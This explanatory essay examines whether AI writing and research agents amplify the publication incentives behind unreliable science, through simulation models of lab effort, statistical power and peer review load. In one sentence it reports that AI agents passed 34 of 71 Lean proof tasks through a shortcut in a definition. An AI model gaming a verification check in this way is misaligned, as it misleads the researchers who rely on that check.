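# Do AI Writing Tools Strengthen the Incentives for Unreliable Research?

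## How research is published, judged and rewarded

Universities and funders use the papers scientists publish, often by counting them, to decide whom to hire, promote and finance. A productivity incentive is any reward, such as a job, a grant, prestige or cash, that depends on how many papers a researcher publishes. Critics have argued for well over a decade that such incentives favour fast work over careful work. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind current writing tools, have made papers much easier to write. If a paper takes less work but brings the same reward, researchers may write more papers, and the extra ones may be worse. But the same systems can rerun an analysis, look for mistakes or check a proof, which makes careful work easier too, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

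### From a study to a line on a CV

In a typical empirical study, researchers pick a hypothesis, collect and analyse data, and write a draft. Many post the draft on a public server as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read before reviewers have judged it. They also send it to a journal or, in fields such as machine learning, to a conference. In peer review, an editor sends the draft to two or three other specialists, who are unpaid and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a careful review takes an expert several hours, and cites an estimate that reviewers gave journals more than 100 million hours in 2020. A 2013 study found that papers took nine to eighteen months on average, depending on the field, to go from submission to publication.

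Peer review catches fewer errors than outsiders tend to assume. In controlled trials where experimenters planted errors in manuscripts, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them. Reviewers rarely rerun a computation, since that can take days or weeks. Peer review therefore relies on authors to check their own work before anyone else sees it.

Editors and reviewers also prefer some sound results to others. As Smaldino and McElreath (2016) point out in *The natural selection of bad science*, a study that supports a new hypothesis is easier to publish than one that fails to. Many researchers whose hypothesis fails never submit the result. Readers therefore see a filtered sample of what laboratories found.

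Published papers go on a researcher's CV, and they begin to count as early as graduate school. A 2025 survey of US graduate students in six disciplines found that about 80% of those in their fifth year or later had published at least one peer-reviewed article, and about 20% had published five or more (Scheitle, Stein and DiGregorio, 2026, *Graduate student publishing in the United States*). US doctoral programmes seldom formally require publication, but search committees often read a student's papers as a sign of future productivity. Many Chinese PhD programmes do require it. Where a doctorate takes three first-author papers, students learn to split one piece of work into several thin papers, which *Journals Operating Predatory Practices Are Systematically Eroding the Science Ethos* describes as salami tactics.

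Competition for jobs pushes researchers to publish more. Smaldino notes in *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods* that new PhDs outnumber new faculty posts five to one in several disciplines. The French research agency CNRS hired junior evolutionary biologists with an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

The reliance on publication counts is clearest in promotion rules. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Of these, 61% mentioned the number of publications, and 72% came with detailed forms and points-based scoring. According to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions 'rely too much on metrics'*, 86% of institutions in the Global South mentioned the number of publications,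 compared with 40% in the Global North.

Committees can also consider qualitative evidence. Lim and colleagues found a qualitative measure of research, such as a narrative account or peer assessment, in 77% of policies. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, summarised in *The state of research assessment* (Farr, 2025), 55% of researchers said that others evaluate them entirely or mostly by metrics, but those metrics include citations as well as paper counts. One Danish clinician in the survey said that grant applications leave more room than promotion does for evidence that is less numeric.

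What the rules leave out may matter as much as what they include. Holst, Faust and Strech (2022), in *Do German university medical centres promote robust and transparent research?*, read the regulations of Germany's 38 university medical centres. All 37 centres whose PhD rules they found required a certain number of publications. One centre's rules mentioned measures such as randomisation or adequate sample size, and one centre's mentioned sharing data or code. Application forms for professorships left out the paper count but included grant money (at 21 of 25 centres) and journal impact factor (at 18 of 25), a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited.

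### What makes a finding reliable

Unreliable research here means published findings that are false, that their own evidence does not support, or that would not hold up if checked. Dull but correct work does not count as unreliable. Reliability is easy to confuse with novelty (nobody has reported this before) and importance (it matters if true), partly because prestigious journals select for all three. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* notes that the best-known venues do not necessarily publish the highest-quality research, since editors also weigh how new and important a finding looks. These criteria can conflict, since a surprising result is easy to publish but surprises people because earlier knowledge made it unlikely to be true.

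The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The false positive rate is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis reports a positive result. By convention, many fields call a result "significant" when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Readers of the literature want to know the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported positive results that are false.

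*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives an example in which researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With power of 80%, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. With a false positive rate of 5%, they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Of the 125 positive results, 45 are wrong, so the false discovery rate is 36%. This is about seven times the rate expected by anyone who took the 5% threshold to mean that one positive finding in twenty is false.

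In general, with base rate *b*, power *W* and false positive rate *α*:

false discovery rate = *α*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*α*(1 − *b*) + *Wb*]

Each term can move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | True positives | False positives | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Half the hypotheses are true | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| Power falls to 24% | 24 | 45 | 65% |
| False positive rate rises to 20% | 80 | 180 | 69% |

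The 24% is realistic for some fields. Smaldino and McElreath found it to be the average power to detect small effects across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences, with no improvement over six decades. The 20% is only an illustration, but researchers can unintentionally raise their false positive rate above 5%, for instance by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses this kind of reasoning to reach the conclusion in its title. Nobody can observe the base rate directly, so the formula is more useful for identifying what drives unreliability than for estimating how much there is.

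Researchers check published work by reproducing it, which means getting the same result from the same data and code, or by replicating it, which means testing the same claim again with new data. A paper can pass the first test and fail the second, because a correct analysis of a sample that is misleading by chance will give the same wrong result each time it is rerun. A failed replication does not prove that the original study was careless. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) lists previously unknown sources of variability among the innocent explanations.

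The research literature had reliability problems before LLMs. In a programme called SCORE, 865 researchers assessed social and behavioural papers from 2009 to 2018. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that the teams could test for reproducibility, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers by collecting new evidence, and 49% of the papers held up.

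Campbell's law is one reason paper counts might have contributed to this. In 1976 the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Sometimes the corruption is deliberate. To show how easily an author could inflate a citation score, one group of researchers wrote six fake papers that cited their own work and posted them on a university server. Their scores on Google Scholar jumped.

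Smaldino and McElreath argue that unreliable research can spread without anyone cheating. Small studies with low statistical power cost little, and a laboratory that runs many of them will get plenty of positive results. If hiring committees count papers, more of that laboratory's students will get jobs, and they will take its habits with them. Smaldino and McElreath tested this reasoning in a simulation of competing laboratories. The law does not specify how large the distortion will be, but it should be smaller when a committee reads the papers as well as counting them.

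### What AI tools do in late 2026

Some researchers use an LLM only to correct the English in a paragraph. Others have it draft a section from notes, summarise earlier work, or write and run the code for a statistical analysis. Agents, which are language models connected to tools and run in a loop, can do the whole job. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. Its developers submitted generated papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. That was one paper of three, at a venue less selective than the main conference, and people still chose the research area and which results to report, as *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) points out.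 Later systems work at a larger scale. *FARS* (2026) presents a system that produced 166 complete papers across 67 topics in AI. Its developers gathered 282 expert reviews of 140 of the papers and judged the output reviewable and occasionally strong.

None of this requires a specialised system any more. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. They roughly estimate that checking everything, including eight proposed laboratory programmes, would take one person more than seven months, so the quality of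 most of the work is still unknown.

Research written with AI can be reliable, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours and obtained a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument written as code. Few human-written papers receive such a strict check. However, Lean confirms only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the paper's claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite one group of agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition. Psychology experiments and clinical trials have no equivalent of Lean.

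### Four questions in one

Asking whether AI writing tools make science less reliable runs together four things that can move separately.

Suppose the laboratories in the earlier example test 2,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000, with everything else unchanged. They now publish 160 true positives and 90 false positives. The false discovery rate is still 36%, but there are twice as many published false findings and twice as many papers for volunteers to review.

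The average paper becomes less reliable if researchers test less plausible hypotheses, run smaller studies or check their work less, and more reliable if AI tools help them avoid mistakes. Average reliability also falls if paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell their authorship, expand faster than everyone else, even if honest scientists are as careful as before.

Most readers cannot redo a study, so they guess at its quality from visible features, or quality signals, such as polished prose. Clear writing used to take time and skill, which made it a rough clue to the care behind a paper, though an unfair one for good scientists writing in a second language. Anyone can now produce clear writing with an LLM.

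Finally, AI tools may change the rewards for careless work relative to careful work, depending on which tasks they speed up. If a careful study takes ten months, a careless one takes two, and each takes another two months to draft, the careless laboratory publishes three papers for every one from the careful laboratory. If AI eliminated drafting time, the ratio would rise to five to one, even though both laboratories saved the same two months per paper. But if AI also cut the careful study from ten months to four by taking over the cleaning, coding and checking, the ratio would fall to two to one, leaving the careful laboratory better placed than before the tools arrived.

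## Models of how rewards for output favour weak methods

A laboratory that publishes three papers for every one from a more careful rival has an advantage with any committee that counts papers. Whether the whole field becomes careless also depends on whom departments hire, whose habits newcomers copy and what happens to people who publish mistakes. Researchers cannot rerun a discipline's history under different rules, so they have built simulations and mathematical models. Most of these models predate LLMs, but several include the fixed amount of work needed to produce any paper, which LLMs have since reduced.

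### A simulation with no cheats

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 honest laboratories, each with a level of power, *W*, and a level of effort, *e*, from 1 to 100. Effort is the care a laboratory takes in its research. More effort reduces false positives but slows output.

In every time step, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*)

A laboratory with the lowest effort therefore starts a study in every step, while one with an effort of 75 does so in 62.5% of steps. The laboratory picks a hypothesis, which has a one in ten chance of being true. If the hypothesis is true, the study comes out positive with probability *W*. If it is false, the study comes out positive with probability

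*α* = *W* ÷ [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*]

The formula is based on the idea that a laboratory can easily get high power by lowering its standards. A laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would never miss a real effect, but it would also accept every false one. Keeping power high while limiting false positives requires more and better data, which takes effort. With *W* at 0.8, an effort of 75 gives a false positive rate of 0.8 ÷ 16, the conventional 5%. An effort of 1 gives 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%.

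Journals in the simulation publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. A laboratory's expected output per step is therefore *h* × [0.1*W* + 0.9*α*]. With power at 0.8 throughout, this gives:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Positive papers per step | Share of them that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 0.078 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
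| 1 | 100% | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory in the table publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It starts only 1.6 times as many studies, so speed explains little of the gap. The rest arises because its studies come out positive 5.4 times as often, and almost all of the extra positives are false. It also publishes more true findings (0.08 per step, against 0.05), but readers would have to distinguish these from the false ones, which it publishes at 0.6 per step.

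After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, which comes mainly from publications. The copy represents a successful scientist's student starting a laboratory. It inherits its parent's power and effort, with a 1% chance that either one shifts slightly. Effort can fall without any laboratory deciding to cut corners, because a laboratory with an effort of 74 publishes about 0.6% more than one with an effort of 75, and repeated copying accumulates such differences over many generations.

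Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8, ran the simulation for a million steps and averaged 50 runs. When they held effort constant and let power change, power rose until every study produced a positive result. They call this case unrealistic because no field would tolerate laboratories that confirm everything, and outsiders can check some parts of power, such as sample size. So they held power at 0.8 and let effort change. Effort collapsed, and the false discovery rate rose. A million steps is about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, and the modellers chose how often and how far habits shift, so the simulation provides evidence about the direction of change but very little about its speed.

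Smaldino and McElreath tested replication as a remedy under generous assumptions. Journals published every replication whatever its result, and a replication earned half the credit of a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained by publishing it. When they then required every laboratory to spend a quarter, or even half, of its studies on replication, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

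Smaldino and McElreath also ran a version in which the replication rate itself could evolve. Their 2023 *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* explains that a bug in this version made laboratories keep using the initial rate of 1% instead of their own evolved rates. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, which describes a rewritten simulation, reports that without the bug laboratories come to do almost nothing but replications, because low-effort replications are rewarded more than new research. Effort still falls to the level in the original paper, though this takes more than a million steps. The rewritten simulation also reproduced the original results for fixed replication rates.

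It may seem odd that such a harsh penalty did not work. To see why, Smaldino and McElreath switched off evolution and compared two fixed groups, half of the laboratories with an effort of 75 and half with an effort of 15. With enough replication, the average careful laboratory did better than the average careless one. But a few careless laboratories were lucky, in that nobody happened to check their false findings, and those few had the highest totals of all. Since the program copies the best of ten, the lucky laboratories set the pattern for the next generation. So the failure of replication depends on how much of the reward goes to those at the very top. An academic job market with five new PhDs for every post is steep in this way, which is one argument for awarding some grants by lottery. (Other researchers have since added random audits to the same simulation, and these come up below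 among the remedies.)

### Small studies as a rational choice

Nobody in that simulation makes choices. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, instead ask what a scientist would do if they were trying to maximise the career value of their publications.

Their scientist has the resources to collect 2,000 observations. Some of these can go to exploratory studies, which look for something new, and the rest to confirmatory studies, which test an earlier finding. The scientist also decides how large each exploratory study should be. Journals accept an exploratory study only if its result is significant at the 5% level. Confirmatory studies are large, and journals may accept them either way. In the baseline case, one in five exploratory hypotheses is true. For each unit of resources spent on exploration, the scientist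 can then expect to publish

*A* × [0.2*W* + 0.8 × 0.05] ÷ (*k* + 2*S*)

papers. Here *S* is the sample size, *k* is the cost of setting up a study, and *A* is the chance that an editor accepts a study of that size, which rises with *S*. Power, *W*, also rises with *S*.

The second term in the square brackets does not depend on sample size, so even a tiny study that could hardly detect a real effect has a 5% chance of a publishable result when its hypothesis is false. Raising power from 15% to 80% nearly triples the share of studies that come out positive, from 7% to 20%, but requires a sample roughly nine times as large. Unless setting up a study is very expensive, the scientist gets more papers by running many small studies. However, 57% of the positive results are false at a power of 15%, compared with 20% at a power of 80%.

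In Higginson and Munafò's model, researchers do best in their careers by spending most of their effort on exploratory studies with a power of 10% to 40%. About half of the published studies then reach wrong conclusions. If researchers got no credit for false positives, the best sample size would quadruple.

They also looked at committees that judge people on a few papers, which many reformers would regard as a cure for paper counting. The UK's national research assessment at the time typically asked researchers for their four best outputs. In the model, career value has two parts. One is a bonus for each novel finding. The other rises with the total number of papers but levels off, and it levels off sooner when committees look at only a few. A scientist judged on a few papers therefore soon gains little from publishing more, and the main way to add career value is to make another novel finding.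 If the novelty bonus is also large, the scientist puts almost all their effort into small exploratory studies.

This result depends on what "best" means to the committee. In the model, the bonus goes to novel papers whether or not they are true. The model doesn't cover a committee that could reliably identify a researcher's four soundest papers, which would create quite different incentives. Higginson and Munafò recommend counting more of a researcher's output and giving less weight to novelty. In their example, doing both leads the scientist to mix exploration with confirmation, but the power of the exploratory studies only rises from about 15% to 20%. For larger gains, they suggest that journals could require bigger samples or stronger statistical evidence, though very strict requirements would leave scientists with little reason to explore.

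Competition to publish first can also favour small samples. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates the evolution of sample sizes when the scientist who publishes a finding first gets most of the credit. A larger sample gives more power but takes longer to collect, giving rivals more time to publish first. The simulated populations evolved towards smaller samples, and *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a reflection on the project by one of the modellers, adds that fiercer competition made this worse. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* describes a similar effect in a game with human players. In the simulation, protecting scientists who come second reduced the damage. The journal eLife and the PLOS journals offer such protection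 by agreeing to publish findings that others have already reported.

Tiokhin and colleagues' other remedy was to raise start-up costs, the resources that each study or paper requires once, whatever its quality. An example is *k* in Higginson and Munafò's model. A scientist who runs ten small studies incurs this cost ten times, while one who puts the same participants into a single large study incurs it once, so higher start-up costs led to larger samples. Higginson and Munafò's formula has the same implication, since a lower *k* reduces the sample size that yields the most exploratory papers per unit of resources.

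Tiokhin and colleagues therefore suggest that preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, may improve research partly because it is a nuisance. They also warn that making science more efficient, for instance by speeding up journals' decisions, could encourage worse work. If the nuisance does help, an LLM that writes a preregistration in a few minutes would remove some of the benefit, although the plan would still limit what researchers could do with their data afterwards.

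Rewarding negative results generously, a popular reform, backfired in the simulation. Scientists ran even smaller studies, because a study too small to detect anything easily produces a negative result, and the reward did not depend on power. This complicates one possible lesson from Smaldino and McElreath. If journals in their simulation accepted negative results as readily as positive ones, the careless laboratory's lead would shrink from nearly ninefold to 1.6-fold, the difference in speed alone. But the literature would then contain many negative results that provided little evidence.

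The assumptions in simulations like these can determine the results. According to the modeller's reflection, one journal's reviewer said the main results seemed rather inevitable given the assumptions. No reviewer checked the code, so the group paid an outside party to do it. Tiokhin and colleagues describe their result as confirming that the reforms are logically coherent, which seems right. The simulation does not measure how much scoop protection or preregistration changes anyone's behaviour.

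### What cheap drafting does to the comparison

Writing is also part of a study's start-up effort, since a careless paper needs an introduction, a survey of earlier work and a discussion just as a careful one does. None of the models described so far treats drafting separately. The arithmetic below generalises the earlier comparison of a careful and a careless laboratory. It uses invented numbers for illustration and does not come from a published model.

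Suppose a careful paper takes *R* months of research, a careless one takes *r* months, and either takes *w* months to draft. In the time the careful laboratory needs for one paper, the careless laboratory finishes

(*R* + *w*) ÷ (*r* + *w*)

papers. As long as *R* is larger than *r*, this ratio rises when *w* falls, because the same saving is a larger share of the careless laboratory's shorter schedule. With *R* = 12 and *r* = 2, cutting drafting from 2 months to 0.2 raises the careless laboratory's advantage from 3.5 to 5.5. It can never exceed *R* ÷ *r*, which is 6 here.

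How much this matters depends heavily on the kind of research:

| Type of work | Careful research (months) | Careless research (months) | Advantage with 2 months of drafting | Advantage with 0.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Reanalysis of an existing dataset | 3 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| A long trial with patients | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Invented results | 12 | 0 | 7 | 61 |

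For a trial that runs for years, drafting time is negligible and so is the effect of reducing it. If the data are already on a server and a careless analysis takes a week, drafting used to be most of the work. Fabrication is the extreme case. Someone who invents results has no research to do, so writing is the entire cost, and a tenfold cut in writing time means ten times as many papers. (The 12 in that row is the time an honest rival needs.)

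The ratio also counts every study as a paper. If laboratories only write up positive results, the careless laboratory has a larger advantage because it gets them more often. If the careful laboratory got positive results 12.5% of the time and the careless one 68%, the rates at the two extremes of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the careless laboratory's advantage in the first example would rise from about 19 to about 30.

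The same formula can favour careful work. In the first example, careless research still takes 2 months, so a careless paper now takes 2.2 months in total. If AI also shortens careful research to below 7.5 months, the careless laboratory's advantage drops below its original 3.5. In general, careful laboratories gain ground when their total time per paper falls by a larger proportion than that of careless laboratories. In the example, the careless total falls by 45%, from 4 months to 2.2, so the careful total has to fall by more than that.

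That condition could easily fail. If AI halved careful research from 12 months to 6 but cut careless research from 2 months to half a month, the careless laboratory's advantage would rise to almost 9. If AI made every stage ten times faster for everyone, the advantage would remain at 3.5, but both laboratories would publish ten times as many papers. AI can shorten the extra months of a careful study when they are spent cleaning data, writing code or checking a proof, but it helps less when they are spent recruiting more participants or waiting for patients to recover.

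In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort collapses however much work drafting takes, because no opposing pressure is strong enough to prevent it. Easier drafting matters more where there is such pressure. For example, a hiring committee that values one careful paper as much as four careless ones would prefer a careful candidate to a careless one who publishes 3.5 times as many papers. If easier drafting raised that ratio to 5.5, the committee would choose the careless candidate without having changed its standards.

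Two recent models address LLMs directly. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between a paper's substance and its presentation. When presentation becomes easier, they put more effort into polish and less into substance, as long as polishing still takes some of their time. If polishing takes no time, it no longer competes with substance and this loss disappears. When execution (coding, calculation and data work) becomes easier, they put more effort into substance, up to a limit set by how hard it is to have and interpret an original idea. Bichler and Gopal count drafting as execution and polish as presentation, so an LLM that does both has opposing effects on the effort put into substance. The modelled authors do not choose how many papers to write, so the model leaves out the temptation to write a second paper, which drives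 the arithmetic above.

In *The unintended consequences of large language models*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model how scientists divide their time between the current paper and the next. In their model, LLMs let scientists work faster, so an hour spent improving the current paper means giving up more progress on the next one. Scientists respond by refining papers less before they move on. In fields where LLMs mainly help to find promising projects, they also become more selective about what they publish, but where LLMs mainly help to turn existing data into papers, they become less selective. In this model, unlike Smaldino and McElreath's, papers can get worse even when scientists are careful and no laboratories are replaced.

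### Are the assumptions reasonable?

Some of Smaldino and McElreath's assumptions make their conclusion harder to reach. The clearest example is that no laboratory in their model cheats. A laboratory that fabricated data would get positive results faster than any honest one, so including such laboratories should speed up the decline.

The assumption that new laboratories inherit their parents' habits matters less than it may seem. Higginson and Munafò reach a similar result with a scientist who inherits nothing and calculates which research strategy would most benefit their career. Smaldino and McElreath also point out that weak methods would spread faster if scientists copied successful rivals. Shared AI tools could speed this up further, because a laboratory can adopt a new way of producing papers in an afternoon. But good habits could spread the same way, for instance if a popular tool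 ran standard statistical checks by default.

I am more sceptical of the assumption that careless work brings no penalty unless someone replicates it. In the simulation, journals accept every positive result and nobody reads it critically. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many committees try to judge quality, and that publication volume is rarely the only thing that makes a career. Some fields have moved towards stricter methods while their members still had to publish. Higginson and Munafò mention genomics, where very large samples and very strict significance thresholds are now standard, and particle physics, where a discovery has to clear a threshold of five standard deviations. Smaldino and McElreath's own finding that statistical power did not improve over six decades is ambiguous too. It is what one would expect in a field that fails to improve, but it is not a record of steady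 decline. (Effort in their sense could have fallen while power remained the same, and nobody has measured effort.)

The chance of getting caught may also depend on how many papers reviewers have to read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds reviewers who, like authors, can cut corners. Reviewer overload is a large enough subject to need its own models.

Finally, Smaldino and McElreath assume throughout that 10% of tested hypotheses are true. The incentive to be careless is weaker in fields where more hypotheses are true. If half were true, the least careful laboratory in the table above would publish 2.8 times as many papers as the most careful one, instead of almost nine times as many, and 45% of its findings would be false instead of 88%. It would then take much less scrutiny to give careful work the advantage.

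### Can theory rescue careful work?

A fixed base rate also implies that effort does nothing to help a laboratory choose what to test. In practice, a laboratory that reads widely and works out its theory in detail should be able to discard many bad ideas before it collects any data. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the simulation to allow for this. In their version, the chance that a laboratory's hypothesis is true is

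[*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)] ÷ *e*

where *b*₀ is the base rate for a laboratory that makes no effort and *b*₁ is the rate that a laboratory approaches as its effort grows. They set these at 1% and 25%. An effort of 2 already gives a 13% chance of testing a true hypothesis, and an effort of 10 gives about 23%.

They compared three situations. When laboratories could only draw on weak hypotheses, of which 1% were true, effort collapsed as it had in Smaldino and McElreath's model. It also collapsed when every laboratory could draw on strong hypotheses, of which 25% were true, without having to work for them. But when laboratories had to make an effort to find the strong hypotheses, effort rose and settled at a high level. The false positive rate fell close to 4%, the lowest their methods allowed, and no replication was needed.

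This is because effort now helps a laboratory to publish. A laboratory that slackens slightly tests more false hypotheses but is still rigorous enough to reject most of them, so it gets fewer positive results and publishes fewer papers. Stewart and Plotkin conclude that pressure to publish can support excellent science in fields with good theory and good methods. They find that when the best available hypotheses are true 25% of the time, this requires a careful laboratory to be able to get its false positive rate down to 8% or lower. A field with better hypotheses can manage with somewhat weaker methods. In their simulations, replication alone does not rescue a field either, but it can be enough when the field already has some theory.

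This is a good reply to the claim that rewards for output must degrade science, but a weaker reply to the worry about AI. One reason comes from the second of the three situations. If an LLM gives every laboratory a list of plausible hypotheses, effort no longer gives anyone an advantage in choosing what to test, and in the simulation effort falls to its minimum. Better hypotheses would still help readers, since 75% of positive results would be false at that point, compared with 99% with weak hypotheses. But if laboratories could get the same hypotheses only through effort, that figure could be as low as about 11%.

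The other reason is that Stewart and Plotkin's good outcome is stable only against small changes. They always find a second stable outcome, in which laboratories make the minimum effort, label every hypothesis as true and publish every study they run. A careful laboratory at the good outcome gets a positive result from fewer than three studies in ten and works more slowly. The good outcome survives because effort in these simulations changes by one point at a time, and the habits in between are worse than either extreme. A laboratory that drifts a little way down therefore loses papers and does not get copied. A laboratory that switched straight to the second outcome's habits would publish more than three times as much as its careful neighbours. Real journals would presumably notice a laboratory that confirmed everything it tested. They would find it harder to notice a new laboratory that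 bought an automated pipeline, tested thousands of hypotheses and submitted only the few hundred that came out positive.

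## Models of peer review when papers become cheap to write

Smaldino and McElreath's simulation has no critical reviewers. Real authors have to persuade an editor and reviewers, who might reject careless work even when hiring committees reward it. Editors and reviewers have a harder job when papers take less effort to write, because they receive more papers and lose some of the clues they used to rely on. Several researchers, most of them writing in 2026, have modeled one or both effects.

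### What an expensive manuscript tells an editor

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a difficult action can reveal something that an observer cannot see. The action has to take less effort for a capable person than for an incapable one, and the reward has to be worth the effort only for the capable person. Suppose that serious attention from a journal is worth ten weeks of work to any author. A researcher with a sound study can write a coherent manuscript in five weeks, while a researcher with a muddled study needs fifteen because the argument keeps failing. Only the researcher with the sound study will write one, so an editor who sees a coherent manuscript learns something about the research without checking it.

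Now suppose an LLM cuts both times by four fifths, to one week for the better researcher and three weeks for the other. The better researcher is still three times as fast, but three weeks is too short to deter the other. Both write the manuscript, so it no longer distinguishes them. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes the written paper as a former "proof of work" and argues that generative AI has broken the link between fluent writing and good research. Some statistical evidence supports this argument.

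Bichler and Gopal show that polish can still help reviewers predict a paper's substance. Among honest papers, able authors produce more of both, so a polished paper is still somewhat more likely to be good. In their model, reviewers who want to predict substance may even give polish more relative weight as it gets easier to produce. But if the pool contains enough papers that are more polished than the average honest paper and have little substance, polish becomes a sign of a weak paper, which hurts good scientists who write well. Authors also gain little from polishing as a group. In the model in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), polishing raises an author's standing relative to rivals, but when everyone does it, the overall acceptance rate stays the same.

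### More submissions, worse decisions

Submitting a paper also signals its quality. Authors have some idea of how good their work is, and a rejection from a prestigious journal can delay publication by months, so many never submit to one. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models how this restraint can break down.

Their elite journal has room for a fixed share of all manuscripts, and a second journal takes everything else. Each author has one manuscript and a rough sense of its quality. Publishing in the elite journal brings a reward *v*, and submitting costs *c*, so an author submits if

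*v* × (chance of acceptance) > *c*

If the reward is five times the cost, authors submit whenever they think their chance of acceptance is above 20%. If the cost halves, that threshold falls to 10%.

The extra submissions force editors to ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones, and reviews become less accurate. Mediocre papers are then more likely to be accepted, and strong ones less likely. Some authors who would not have submitted now do, which adds to the load and makes reviews even less accurate.

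Bergstrom and Gross trace the start of the loop mainly to the growing career rewards for publishing in top journals. Their equations depend only on the ratio of the reward for publishing, *v*, to the cost of submitting, *c*, so lowering the cost has the same effect as raising the reward. An LLM can reformat a rejected paper for the next journal in minutes, but it cannot shorten the wait for a decision, which is also part of *c*, so the total cost may fall only modestly.

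The following figures come from solving Bergstrom and Gross's equations for their main example, and the paper itself does not report them. The journal has room for 20% of manuscripts, and the reward is five times the cost. About 55% of authors submit. If the cost halves and reviewers stay equally accurate, 74% submit. If reviews also become noisier as the load grows, at the rate Bergstrom and Gross assume in another example, about 77% submit. With these settings, most of the increase comes directly from the lower cost, and the noisier reviews add a little.

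If authors wrote twice as many manuscripts of the same average quality, submissions to the elite journal would rise by only about 13%, because tougher competition would persuade more authors not to submit there. This assumes that the cost of submitting, the accuracy of reviews and the number of slots stay the same, and that authors judge their chances correctly. The manuscripts they hold back would still go to other journals, which may also need reviewers.

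Adding elite journals increases the reviewing load, because authors can take rejected papers to new reviewers elsewhere. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case with unlimited journals and authors who know exactly how good their papers are. Only authors whose papers belong in the elite journals submit, and they keep resubmitting until one accepts. Since every submitted paper is eventually accepted, the only effect of rejections is to deter other authors by making submission too burdensome.

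Several changes could slow the loop. Editors can reject more papers without sending them to reviewers, which benefits authors, readers and reviewers in the model with a single elite journal. Journals that share a pool of reviewers will do this too rarely, since each gets the full benefit of another review but bears only part of the harm from tiring the reviewers. Journals could also pay reviewers, stop sending revised papers back to them, or pass reviews of rejected papers on to the next journal. Universities could attach less prestige to top journals. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, and others have modelled submission fees and quotas, but if only one journal made submitting harder, it might lose its best authors.

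Bergstrom and Gross think a complete breakdown, with every author submitting everything, is unlikely under reasonable settings. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that Liu and Tan's model of a similar loop instead ends in a sharp collapse, which only reviewers who are better at telling strong papers from weak ones can prevent. AI might supply some of that ability. In the benchmark's tests, AI reviewers left more comments on the weaker of two papers in 66% to 83% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

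### An editor who cannot see quality

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) instead examines how thoroughly to review each paper, and asks what the best possible editor could achieve as research becomes easier to produce.

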